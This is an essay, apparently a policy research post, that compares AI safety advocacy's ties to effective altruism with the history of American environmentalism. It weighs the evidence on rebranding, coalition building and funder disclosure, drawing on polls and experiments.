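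The midterms, including Leading the Future's defeat in South Carolina, were a weak test of the campaign against effective altruism, since candidates win or lose for many reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his warnings about AI, said before the election that AI was not the issue most Americans cared about most, and that it shouldn't be. Someone who wants stricter AI rules might vote based on grocery prices, choose a candidate who opposes those rules, and never learn that the candidate's party has declared effective altruism an enemy.

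## What happened to environmentalism

American environmentalism lost much of its conservative support long before the Trump administration attacked effective altruism. In 1991, 71% of Americans said that protecting the environment should come before economic growth, and Republicans called themselves environmentalists about as often as Democrats did. The parties have since moved far apart. Yet many companies whose managers would never call themselves environmentalists now measure their emissions and redesign their packaging. This history can help show why the movement's name lost support and whether its proposals had to fail too.

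### How the parties moved apart

Support for environmentalism surged in the 1980s, according to AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States*. It grew faster among Republicans, closing the gap with Democrats by the end of the decade. Over the next two decades, Democrats' support stayed about the same while Republicans' fell sharply. On similar questions in Gallup polls, the gap grew from 15 percentage points in 1997 to more than 50 in 2021. In 2023, Gallup found that 74% of Republicans and 17% of Democrats would put economic growth ahead of the environment, the widest difference it had recorded on that question.

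Opinions of the movement itself also diverged. In 2000, 80% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans thought it had done more good than harm. Ten years later the figures were 75% and 49%, according to Gallup (2010).

Americans in both parties became less likely to call themselves environmentalists. About three-quarters of Americans did in 1989, 63% in 1995, 50% in 1999 and 41% in 2021, when Gallup found that 50% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans did. The parties had hardly differed before 1999, so both probably started near three-quarters, which would mean Democrats fell by about 25 points and Republicans by about 50. If whatever put off Democrats affected Republicans equally, party politics explains only about half of the Republicans' fall.

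Gallup suggests other causes. Recycling became routine, so people may have stopped seeing it as a sign of environmentalism. The word may also have become less common or changed meaning.

Support for environmental policy held up better than the movement's name. In March 2026 Gallup found that 58% of Americans would put the environment ahead of economic growth, down 13 points from 1991, and that 63% thought the government was doing too little. Evidently a movement's name can become unpopular while most people still support much of its agenda.

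### Why Republicans turned away

Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, two political scientists, think Republican voters became sceptical about climate change mainly in reaction to Democratic leaders. For *Party Cues in the News* (2020), they used nearly 200 polls to measure scepticism between 1986 and 2014, and software to track what party leaders said about climate change in the news. When Democratic leaders spoke up more for climate science, scepticism among Republican voters rose afterwards. According to Big Think, changes in opinion did not predict changes in what the leaders said, so the politicians were probably not just following the voters. Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment in which about 3,000 Americans read a statement about the scientific consensus along with a message from a Democratic or Republican politician, and the results supported the same conclusion.

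There is another possible explanation for the polls. Democrats talked about the climate most when they were proposing treaties and energy taxes, which many Republicans would have disliked whoever proposed them. In the autumn of 1997, for example, President Clinton's administration campaigned for the Kyoto climate treaty. The psychologist Jon Krosnick and two colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the campaign and found that the opinions of strong Democrats and strong Republicans had moved further apart, although average opinion had barely changed. The surveys can't show whether people were reacting to Clinton or to the treaty.

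Other researchers blame organised opposition from industry. Oil, coal and car companies funded groups that disputed the science, and conservative think tanks published much of the case against it. The sociologists Peter Jacques, Riley Dunlap and Mark Freeman examined 141 books that played down environmental problems and linked more than 92% of them to such think tanks. Merkley and Stecula reply in the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* that there is "relatively little evidence" that this campaign reached the public directly. But a think tank that persuades a senator can also change the minds of voters who trust the senator, so much of the industry's influence on the public may have come through party leaders.

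People may also doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed remedy, a tendency called solution aversion. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested this in four studies. In one, participants read a scientific statement about rising temperatures along with a possible policy response. When the response was a carbon tax or another regulation, 22% of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement indicated, compared with 55% when the response relied on the free market, such as innovation in green technology (*How solution aversion and global warming prescriptions polarize the climate debate*, 2014). The remedy made no difference to Democrats' beliefs. But people who supported gun control showed the same bias in a study about crime, so it is not limited to conservatives.

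Troy Campbell told Duke Today that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem" (*Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently*, 2014). Something similar could happen with AI. A conservative who hears that advanced AI is dangerous, and that the remedy is a licensing agency or a global halt, has a reason to doubt the danger even if nobody mentions effective altruism. A less intrusive remedy might remove that reason, but renaming the group behind the proposal would not.

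Changing a message may have an effect much smaller than 33 points, however. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans. Six of the messages changed attitudes, by between 1 and 4 points, and the effects differed little between the parties. None made people donate more to environmental groups. Campbell and Aaron Kay co-wrote the study. Reinhart and Pobis (2026), in *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides*, report that the message about scientific consensus was the most effective at convincing people that the world had warmed. Another recent study found that appeals to conservative values did not bring liberals and conservatives closer together on the environment. FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* lists that study as a failed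 replication.

The explanation that most resembles the source effect is the image of activists. Nadia Bashir, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, and her colleagues asked Americans to describe a typical environmentalist. The most common answers included "tree-hugger" and "hippie", according to Sightline's *Who me an environmentalist* (2013). In a later experiment, 140 Americans read an article urging people to protect the environment. Some read that its author organised rallies, others that the author raised money through social events, and the rest learned nothing about the author's activism. Jezebel's *Nobody Likes Feminists or Environmentalists* reports that participants were less willing to follow the advice when it came from the rally organiser, who fit the stereotype of an activist, than in the other two cases.

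The study was small, with fewer than 50 people per version if the groups were equal, and it measured what people intended to do. Still, its result could help explain why Democrats also dropped the name. The split between the parties fits better with party leaders' messages and a dislike of regulation than with the image of activists.

The gap over AI has opened differently so far. Liberals became more worried, while conservatives hardly changed. If Merkley and Stecula are right, conservatives could still turn against AI safety as more Democrats take up the cause.

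### The light bulb experiment

*Political Ideology Affects Energy-Efficiency Attitudes and Choices* (Gromet, Kunreuther and Larrick, 2013) describes an experiment with light bulbs in which a few words changed people's choices even though the product stayed the same. In a survey of 657 American adults conducted before the experiment, more conservative people were less willing to invest in energy-efficient technology, mainly because they cared less about cutting carbon emissions. Lower bills and independence from foreign oil had broader appeal.

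The researchers then gave 210 other people $2 each to spend on a light bulb and let them keep the change. Everyone learned that a compact fluorescent bulb would last 9,000 hours longer than an ordinary bulb and cut energy costs by 75%. The fluorescent bulb carried a sticker that read "Protect the Environment" for some participants and a blank sticker for others. It cost $1.50 for some people and 50 cents for others, while the ordinary bulb always cost 50 cents.

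*Environmental Labels May Discourage Conservatives from Buying Energy-Efficient Products*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, describes an experiment in which people chose between two light bulbs. When the fluorescent bulb cost $1.50 and had a blank sticker, most people bought it, and liberals and conservatives did so at about the same rate. Moderates and conservatives bought it less often when it had an environmental sticker. When both bulbs cost 50 cents, all but one person chose the fluorescent bulb, whatever the sticker said.

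People who rejected the bulb because of the sticker still recognised that the bulb would save them more money, Gromet told Handwerk (2013) in *Pro-Environment Light Bulb Labeling Turns Off Conservatives, Study Finds*. She saw no significant boost among liberals to make up for the lost buyers. Mother Jones' *Liberals and light bulbs* (2013) points out that the sticker's estimated effect was negative even for mild liberals, and that only strong liberals became more likely to buy the bulb. Calling the result a conservative backlash therefore leaves out many of the people the sticker put off.

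The experiment was small. If its four groups were equal, each had about 52 people. Suppose that 60% of people would buy the expensive bulb. The margin of error for a difference between two such groups is then

1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 52) ≈ 0.19

or 19 percentage points. The researchers gained some precision by analysing the whole range of political views, but a sample this size can't show reliably how large the effect is.

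No exact replication seems to be public, but larger studies of similar messages have mostly found no backlash. Kunreuther co-wrote one of them, *Planet or pocketbook?* (Forster, Kunreuther and Weber, 2021), which asked 1,436 American homeowners how likely they were to insulate and seal their homes, on a scale from 1 to 7. All of them read about the savings, and some also read that the work would help limit climate change. Adding the climate message raised liberals' average answer by 0.46 points and conservatives' by only 0.03. A different message, about stewardship of the country and energy independence, raised conservatives' average by 0.46 and liberals' by 0.54. The study measured only intentions, and the difference between liberals' and conservatives' reactions to the climate message could have been due to chance.

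Studies of real choices give similar results. In *Which Consumers Change Their Food Choices in Response to Carbon Footprint Labels?*, Lenk, Chandon and Doshi (2025) put carbon grades from A to E on food in two experiments, with 715 and 1,233 Americans. Liberals and centrists switched to food with lower emissions. Conservatives changed their choices little or not at all, but the grades did not lead them to choose food with higher emissions.

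Republicans responded strongly to carbon labels in another experiment. In *Recurrent carbon labels induce bipartisan effects in environmental choices under risk* (Rahmani Azad, Cohen and Hahnel, 2025), Americans chose repeatedly between a small, certain gain and a gamble that usually paid more but occasionally lost a lot. For some participants, the gamble also caused real carbon emissions, because the researchers bought and destroyed fewer emission permits when people chose it. Republicans took the safe option 30% of the time when there were no emissions and 55% when a label reminded them of the emissions in every round. The figures for Democrats were 33% and 68%.

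The sticker on the bulb carried a slogan, while the later labels showed how much carbon each choice would emit. That may be why only the sticker caused a backlash, although the studies also differed in products, prices and years. For AI, this suggests that a company might accept a report of a model's dangerous-capability test results more readily than a badge describing the model as "aligned with humanity's long-term future".

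Price also mattered, since the sticker made no difference when the better bulb cost nothing extra. Home solar panels show a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Democratic homeowners are about 1.45 times as likely as Republicans to install them, but Republicans respond more strongly as the financial benefits improve, according to PsyPost's *Republicans slower to adopt solar panels*. An AI company might likewise adopt a cheap safety test regardless of who proposed it, but consider the proposer's politics when the test delays a product.

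### How companies adopted environmental practices

In *From Heresy to Dogma* (1997), the management scholar Andrew Hoffman describes four periods in how the American chemical and oil industries approached the environment. In the 1960s companies treated pollution as a technical problem that they could solve themselves. From 1970 they treated it as a matter of complying, usually reluctantly, with the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In the 1980s they began to describe protecting the environment as a social responsibility, and from about 1988 many made it part of their business strategy.

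Hoffman argues that the later changes came as insurers, investors, customers and competitors began to care about pollution. A manager could then defend an environmental measure in terms the company already used, such as cost, legal risk or quality. Suppose a factory spends $2 million on equipment to recover a solvent and saves $800,000 a year by reusing it. The equipment pays for itself in two and a half years, so a manager can approve it without caring about pollution. The manufacturer 3M started a programme on this principle in 1975, called "Pollution Prevention Pays".

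McDonald's is the best-known example of a company working directly with environmentalists. In the late 1980s activists ran a "McToxics" campaign against its foam hamburger boxes, and some customers posted used boxes back to the company. In August 1990 McDonald's and the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an advocacy group with scientists and economists on its staff, set up a joint task force on waste. EDF took no money from McDonald's and could publish its own conclusions if the two disagreed. EDF staff also worked in a restaurant to learn what was practical in the kitchens.

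That November McDonald's announced it would replace the foam boxes with paper wrapping, which took up much less space in the rubbish. The task force later recommended 42 changes, such as smaller napkins and deliveries in reusable containers. By EDF's count, McDonald's avoided 300 million pounds of packaging over the following decade. The company put the changes into its ordinary specifications for suppliers, who had to follow them whatever they thought of environmentalism.

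EDF was open about being an environmental group. Its independence made its approval valuable to a company that customers distrusted, much as METR's independence is useful to Anthropic. The partnership is therefore weak evidence that a movement must disguise itself to influence a company. EDF needed to propose changes that a restaurant could make and that its managers could justify to their superiors.

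This approach has limits. The McDonald's task force was about waste, and paper wrapping did not threaten the company's main business as selling less beef would have. Companies can also adopt environmental language without changing what they do. After a leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the chemical industry created a code of conduct called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied its early years in the United States and found that members reduced their pollution no faster than other chemical companies, and possibly more slowly. The code had no effective penalties at the time.

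Presenting safety as a business risk also fails when the possible harm is much larger than the company. For example, an AI company worth $1 trillion could earn $3 billion by releasing a model without further tests, at a one-in-1,000 risk of a disaster that kills a million people. The company can lose no more than its own value, so its expected loss is at most $1 billion and the release looks profitable. If each life is worth $10 million, the expected harm to the public is $10 billion. A manager who thinks only about business risk will protect the model's weights from theft, but may still release the model too early. Preventing that requires a law, or managers who care about more than the company's losses.

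### The ozone treaty

Governments took that further step to protect the ozone layer, and conservatives led two of the most important governments involved. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1987 the United States and other countries agreed in Montreal to halve production of the main CFCs before the end of the century. The US Senate approved the treaty 83 to 0, and President Reagan signed the ratification in 1988. Britain's Conservative prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, who had trained as a chemist, soon pressed for stricter limits.

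Some of Reagan's officials opposed the treaty. His interior secretary, Donald Hodel, reportedly suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. The State Department and the EPA argued for it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, drawing on EPA estimates, later put the treaty's benefits to the United States, mostly from preventing skin cancer, at about $3.6 trillion and its costs at $21 billion. Even if no other country had acted, the United States would have gained about $1.4 trillion at the same cost. An official who cared only about Americans could therefore support the treaty.

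Environmentalists were involved throughout. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental law group, had sued the EPA to make it regulate CFCs, and the settlement set a timetable for a decision. Reagan still backed the Montreal Protocol. But the parties held similar views on the environment at the time, so the case is not evidence that association with a movement would do as little harm once the movement had become partisan.

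Industry's position also helped. DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they brought in only about 2% of its revenue. It announced its support for international limits in 1986 and expected to sell the substitutes. Climate change has been much harder to address, because the whole economy depends on fossil fuels and oil companies have no comparable substitute to sell. Leading AI developers resemble the oil companies in this respect, because a limit on their most advanced models would affect the product that brings OpenAI and Anthropic nearly all their income.

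Cutting CFCs also benefited Americans even if other countries kept using them. The same is probably true of AI safety tests and accident reports, but probably not of a long pause if the Trump administration is right about China.

### When a movement has a radical wing

The McToxics campaigners probably made EDF look more reasonable to McDonald's. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect, in which a movement's moderates gain support by comparison with its radicals. The effect is negative if the moderates lose support because people blame them for what the radicals do.

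In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group, which was always described the same way, and a second group whose tactics and agenda were each either moderate or radical. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, increased support for the moderate group by making it seem less radical, so that participants identified with it more. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

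Other studies had partly similar results. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments. The presence of radicals raised support for the moderates in the British experiment, which had 485 participants, and lowered support for the radicals in the American one, which had 455. The protest group Just Stop Oil blocked London's M25 motorway in 2022. Among 1,415 people in Britain surveyed before and after the protest, those who became more aware of the group also became more supportive of the moderate Friends of the Earth.

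Extreme tactics can still damage the cause. In three earlier experiments, reported in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, Feinberg and Willer found that blocking traffic, damaging property and using inflammatory language made people identify less with a movement and support it less. Both sets of results can be right, because a moderate group may gain support while the movement as a whole loses it.

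Yudkowsky's call for a worldwide halt is a radical agenda, but very few supporters of AI safety use radical tactics. The 2022 results suggest that his demand alone should not make METR or a bill on incident reports more popular. Any increase in support for moderates also depends on people seeing them and the radicals as separate groups. When officials call everyone from Yudkowsky to a government tester a "doomer", they make that distinction harder to see, and moderates are more likely to share the blame for what the most extreme members do.

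### Animal welfare at companies that sell meat

Supporters of animal rights believe that people should not raise animals for food, a view that no hamburger chain could accept. But after years of criticism and protest, McDonald's began inspecting its suppliers' slaughterhouses in 1999. Temple Grandin, an animal scientist who designs slaughterhouses and eats meat, wrote the tests. In one test, an inspector counts how many cattle a worker stuns at the first attempt, and a plant needs at least 95% to pass. About 30% of the beef plants in a 1996 survey reached that level, compared with about 90% in 1999.

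McDonald's promised in 2015 to stop buying eggs from caged hens for its American restaurants within ten years, and finished early. Open Philanthropy later paid for campaigns that won similar promises from other companies, so effective altruists have already helped change an industry that rejects the philosophy behind their request. Unlike the waste task force, these campaigns seldom offered to save a company money. They asked for one specific change that anyone could check, and threatened bad publicity if the company refused.

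### How well the comparison fits AI safety

Environmentalism was a mass movement. About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in 1970, and at the movement's height three-quarters of adults called themselves environmentalists. AI safety had around 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, and hardly any voters know what effective altruism is, so that label has far fewer supporters to lose. But a small movement also has few members who can correct an opponent's description of it, and it can threaten a hostile politician with the loss of far fewer votes than environmentalists could.

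Pollution was also easier to notice. Americans in the 1970s could smell smog and see oil on beaches on television. The worst harms that AI safety researchers fear have not happened, so people have to judge them from arguments, tests and smaller accidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. In this respect AI resembles climate change in the 1990s, when most of the serious damage was still to come. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) explains that people rely on signals from their party when they can't easily judge the science themselves. Visible accidents may make people rely less on those signals, although decades of visible warming have not ended the disagreement over climate.

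Ozone negotiators could rely on physical measurements. Scientists had recorded ozone over one Antarctic station since the 1950s, and governments could count tonnes of CFCs. Nobody has an equivalent unit for dangerous AI, as the dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic over perplexity shows. Until one exists, safety rules will depend more on evaluators' judgement, and the association with effective altruism may matter more for AI than the environmental label did for ozone.

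AI is more like ozone depletion than climate change because few companies are involved. Fewer than ten developers train most of the leading models, and they rely on a handful of chip suppliers, whereas billions of people burn fossil fuels. An agreement among a few companies could cover most of the immediate danger. That advantage may not last, because training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper and open-weight models spread beyond their developers' control.

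AI safety differs most from environmentalism in its position inside the industry. Some people with ties to effective altruism work at Anthropic and can argue for a safety measure in the meeting where the company decides on it, without always having to justify it in terms of cost and quality first. Environmentalists did not found Exxon or DuPont, and EDF had to persuade McDonald's from outside. But critics could not plausibly accuse EDF of wanting to increase McDonald's sales, while they can accuse a safety advocate with Anthropic shares of wanting rules that suit Anthropic, even if the advocate has no ties to effective altruism.

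## Whether dropping the label or widening the coalition works

AI safety advocates who think the link with effective altruism hurts them can deny the link, rename their organisations, let other people argue for AI safety, or admit the ties and defend them. They have tried all four since 2025, mostly without measuring the results.

### Disowning the label

Anthropic is the best-known example of a company denying an association with effective altruism. In March 2025 its president, Daniela Amodei, told *Wired* that she was no expert on effective altruism and did not identify with the name, which she called "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee who helps shape Claude's character, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that the movement was not a theme there. Curi and Caputo report that Dario Amodei has also insisted in interviews that he is not a member.

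Users of the Effective Altruism Forum soon accused Anthropic of not being candid about its ties to the movement. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign Giving What We Can's pledge, and Amanda Askell was the 67th. At the time, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, had co-founded one of the movement's largest funders.

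Others on the forum thought the charge unfair. They argued that the two women's remarks came to only 44 words in a long article, and that a pledge made a decade ago does not make someone a member of a movement for life. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist gave what seems the fairest description, saying that the company has far more of the movement's character than almost any other large firm but far less than an effective altruist organisation. Daniela Amodei later similarly compared herself to someone who shares parts of a political ideology without belonging to a party.

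The dispute mixes up two claims. "I am not an effective altruist" is about how someone sees herself, and may well be true. "The company has little to do with effective altruism" is something other people can check. If they find that it is misleading, they have a reason to doubt the speaker on other subjects too. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company habitually shades the truth. Such a company would play down an awkward connection 80% of the time, and a candid one 20% of the time. Once the reader learns that the company has played one down, the chance that it habitually shades the truth rises to

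(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%

Losing trust seriously harms Anthropic because the company asks outsiders to take its word on things they can't check, such as the evidence it redacted from METR's report.

Denying the ties also lets critics present facts that were already public as discoveries. After *The Wall Street Journal* profiled Askell in February 2026, Orlowski (2026) wrote in *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots* that the fallout had revealed an influence "previously kept well hidden". Open Philanthropy had described several of the personal ties on a public web page nine years earlier.

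Distancing itself from the movement did not protect Anthropic from the Trump administration. When Sacks attacked the company in October 2025, Dario Amodei answered that it and the administration "want the same thing", as 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports. The White House memo of September 2026 still placed both Amodeis among the people who built the movement. The distancing may have reassured customers or investors, but nobody seems to have asked them whether it did.

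People who quietly drop the label can also make things worse for those who keep it. If 10 of a movement's 100 best-known members are disreputable and 60 of the respectable ones stop using its name, the disreputable share rises from 10% to 25%. Dropping the label may be sensible for each person who does it, so the movement can lose its most reassuring members without anyone intending it.

### Renaming the organisation

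Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It said it changed its name mainly because it was working more with donors other than Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and it continued to fund AI safety. The new name does very little to hide its link to effective altruism, because reporters usually mention the old one too. Scribner, for example, called it an "EA-linked organization" formerly named Open Philanthropy.

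Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also kept studying how people might lose control of AI, and in July it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. The change brought its work closer to effective altruism's priorities and further from those of AI ethics researchers, even though the new name sounds less connected to the movement.

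The American institute changed more. When the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI kept its voluntary testing agreements with companies and its work on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also took on assessing foreign models and opposing burdensome foreign regulation. A few months later it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found weaker and less secure than American ones.

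| New name | What continued | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grants for AI safety | More emphasis on working with other donors |
| AI Security Institute | Tests for severe risks, research on control | Dropped bias and free speech, added criminal misuse |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Voluntary tests for cyber and weapons risks | Added foreign models and resistance to foreign rules |

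The American institute might have closed if it had kept "safety" in its name, since Trump had already revoked Biden's order on AI. That is a guess, but the new name probably made the institute easier for his officials to defend. Collin Burns's removal suggests that they remained suspicious of people with certain connections even after the name changed.

### New messengers

Of all the messengers for AI safety, Pope Leo XIV would be the hardest for opponents to describe as an effective altruist. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is about protecting the human person in the age of AI, *Newsweek* reported. In October he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to Catholic World News. He could reach far more people than any safety organisation, but he bases his argument on human dignity rather than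 forecasts of extinction. He also warned against giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, which many effective altruists are undecided about.

Senator Bernie Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at their institute's offices in Berkeley in February 2026. Transformer argues that he was first to take up AI safety because his politics centres on resisting unaccountable billionaires. But allies on AI can oppose each other on other matters. In a North Carolina congressional primary in March, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, while a super PAC led by the AI safety advocate Brad Carson supported the incumbent, Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won (Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*).

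Some conservatives have their own objections to the industry. Thayer (2026), in *AI Must Serve Human Flourishing*, accuses technology leaders such as Google's co-founder Larry Page of being content for AI to replace humanity. In May 2026 more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Steve Bannon, asked him to require testing and government approval of potentially dangerous models before release. Their letter mentioned biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and manipulation of financial markets, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). None of the three state laws requires such approval, so on this point these Trump supporters asked for more than effective altruists' allies had won. The day after Axios reported the letter, the Institute for Family Studies' *Could MAGA Turn Trump Against AI?* (2026) described an "AI safety movement within MAGA" that could overtake the industry's supporters in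 the White House.

Parents and workers have usually campaigned about AI harms other than loss of human control. In September 2025, parents who blamed chatbots for their children's deaths testified in the Senate, and the next month California required companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Waging Nonviolence (2026) calls unions perhaps the most important front line of resistance to AI, but its examples are about contract protections and Amazon's monitoring of its workers. These campaigns have won rules that companies must follow, but these would do little to stop a model from escaping its developers' control.

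Opposition to data centres has spread fastest. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that more than 800 community groups in 49 states were organising against them in 2026, and that the number more than doubled in three months. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* reports that only a little over 1,000 people had, at last count, committed to a planned march on Washington against superintelligence. Most of the local groups worry about water, electricity bills and who profits. A group could stop a data centre in its own county without affecting whether anyone tests the models that run elsewhere.

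### What happened to Humans First

Humans First, which organised the conservatives' letter, shows how hard it is to find new messengers for a cause while its old backers are still involved. Two people from Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety incorporated the group in January 2026, and the centre gave it a start-up loan. It launched in March with a left wing under the progressive organiser Alex McCoy and a right wing under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party activist who had helped organise the rally in Washington on 6 January 2021. A month later it became purely conservative, with Kremer as chair. She told the Washington Examiner, in *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), that left and right "operate in completely different ways".

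Opponents still applied the effective altruist label after the change. The Center for AI Safety had received more than $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy between November 2022 and early 2024, and opponents called Humans First a fake grassroots campaign. *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)* reports that Sacks promoted an article describing the campaign as an effective altruist infiltration of the right. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that criticism from conservatives seems to have played a large part in the rebrand, which then made the criticism worse.

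Kremer says that she had not heard of effective altruism until a few months earlier and that she is not for sale. Her sincerity isn't really in doubt, and Hendrycks is one of effective altruism's harshest critics. But she would not say how large the loan was, and the group had not repaid it by the summer. Her refusal and the lending centre's known donors were enough for opponents to raise suspicion without proving that anyone controlled her.

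The group's focus also drifted that summer, when it joined local residents in protests against data centres. In Kenilworth, New Jersey, more than 30 people with widely varying politics turned out in heavy rain and wildfire smoke. They were there to stop data centre construction, not to support the testing regime in the group's letter. Few of those who spoke to Transformer knew much about Humans First beyond its name.

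### McCoy and Leicht

McCoy, who has since left Humans First, thinks AI safety cannot win without a mass coalition. He told Transformer that Congress will act on AI regardless, and that the organised groups that take part will shape what it does. He thinks safety advocates need allies with votes because the industry will always have more money. In his view, job losses, surveillance and harm to children stem from the same problem that worries people who fear extinction, which is that a few unaccountable billionaires are gathering enormous power. He can also point to a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, in which every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI.

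Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argued against building a popular movement in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), saying that advocates would be unable to control it. He expects that such a movement would be "captured by reductive overtones", as quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, and would promote bad policy. A moratorium on data centres rallies a crowd more easily than a rule on model testing, but it may do less to prevent a catastrophe. He thinks the field's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could lose both. In the discussion of his essay, he or another participant also warned that a movement started by insiders would suffer when opponents called it fake, an accusation that Humans First faced the following spring.

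Their disagreement comes down to two probabilities: that a law passes, and that it still covers catastrophic risk when it does. Suppose that experts working alone have a 10% chance of getting a federal law, and that 90% of such laws would cover catastrophic risk. Their chance of success is 9%. If a mass coalition has a 40% chance of getting a law, it does better only if the share *r* of its laws that cover catastrophic risk satisfies

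0.4 × r > 0.09

or *r* greater than 22.5%. McCoy could therefore be right even if most of the coalition's laws left catastrophic risk out. If the coalition's chance of getting a law were only 15%, *r* would have to be above 60%, and Leicht's worry would be much more serious.

There is some evidence for each of them. Small expert groups sponsored SB 53, and Newsom signed it a few weeks after Leicht's essay, although no mass movement backed it. The broad coalition's clearest success was helping to block the proposed ban on state AI laws. In July 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, abandoned a compromise on the ban because she feared for children and musicians, and the Senate then dropped it. People who disagree about why AI needs rules can easily unite to stop Congress from forbidding them, but to write a new law they have to agree on what it should say.

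A movement's leaders are also held responsible for what its supporters do. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a man who had posted in an online chat run by the protest group PauseAI, which condemned the attack. OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed the rhetoric of "doomers", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Center for AI Safety had earlier hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words. Transformer argues that organised politics gives angry people an alternative to violence, which is plausible, but nobody has tested it in the case of AI.

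*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* similarly argues that safety advocates should stick to one cause. If an astronomer warned that an asteroid was about to hit Earth but kept commenting on zoning, listeners would doubt that she believed it. The essay says prominent safety advocates raise the same doubt whenever they post about housing or campus culture. Advocates can follow this advice and still build a coalition, since a union and a church can work together on an AI bill without adopting each other's other causes. Humans in Control, a cross-partisan group that Vael Gates founded in January 2026, is trying something like this. It tells the public that AI should help people and not replace them, but its ultimate goal is an international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control.

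### Owning the association

Leaders of effective altruism have mostly answered the 2026 attacks by explaining themselves. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that "people are curious to learn about us now". He saw a chance to be more open, and stressed that global health has long received much more of the movement's money than AI. Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, was glad that the movement has no leader, even though this means its story sometimes goes untold.

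Peter Singer was more combative, writing that the movement had been right about AI for some time and contrasting its work for poor people with Trump's cuts to foreign aid and taxes. This may have encouraged members, but it invites Republicans to see effective altruism as part of the opposition. In *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)*, a conservative member asked for a stronger public defence and warned that conservatives would rightly treat the movement as an enemy if it became another left-wing cause. He suggested talking to open-minded conservative commentators instead of arguing with the president. Other members preferred to say nothing, because Trump might soon lose interest and a reply could prolong the fight. One noted that Wikipedia's page on effective altruism had drawn less traffic than during the FTX collapse.

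Openness can help a group even if it doesn't win such arguments, because an opponent cannot expose a tie that the group has already disclosed. In a 1993 mock-jury study by the psychologists Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle, jurors judged a defendant less harshly when his own lawyer revealed his past convictions than when the prosecution did. Lawyers call this tactic "stealing thunder". It might work similarly for disclosing a funder's name, although a hearing on an AI bill differs from a trial.

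Disclosure can reduce support, because it tells people about a tie they might never have heard of. Suppose a safety group stays silent, and 30% of a committee find out anyway and become 20 percentage points less likely to support a bill. Support falls by 6 points. If the group tells everyone, and its candour reduces each member's drop to 5 points, support falls by only 5. Among the general public, where perhaps 2% would find out, support falls by 0.4 points if the group stays silent and still falls by 5 if it tells everyone. A safety group therefore has good reason to list its funders on its website and in its briefings for officials, but little reason to open a television advertisement with them. It should also answer truthfully when anyone asks.

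Organizations and donors differ in how openly they discuss funding. Transformer said in its article on Humans First that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving, so readers could judge whether it went easy on the group. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that when reporters asked about the money behind safety influencers, Coefficient Giving declined to comment and Jaan Tallinn did not respond.

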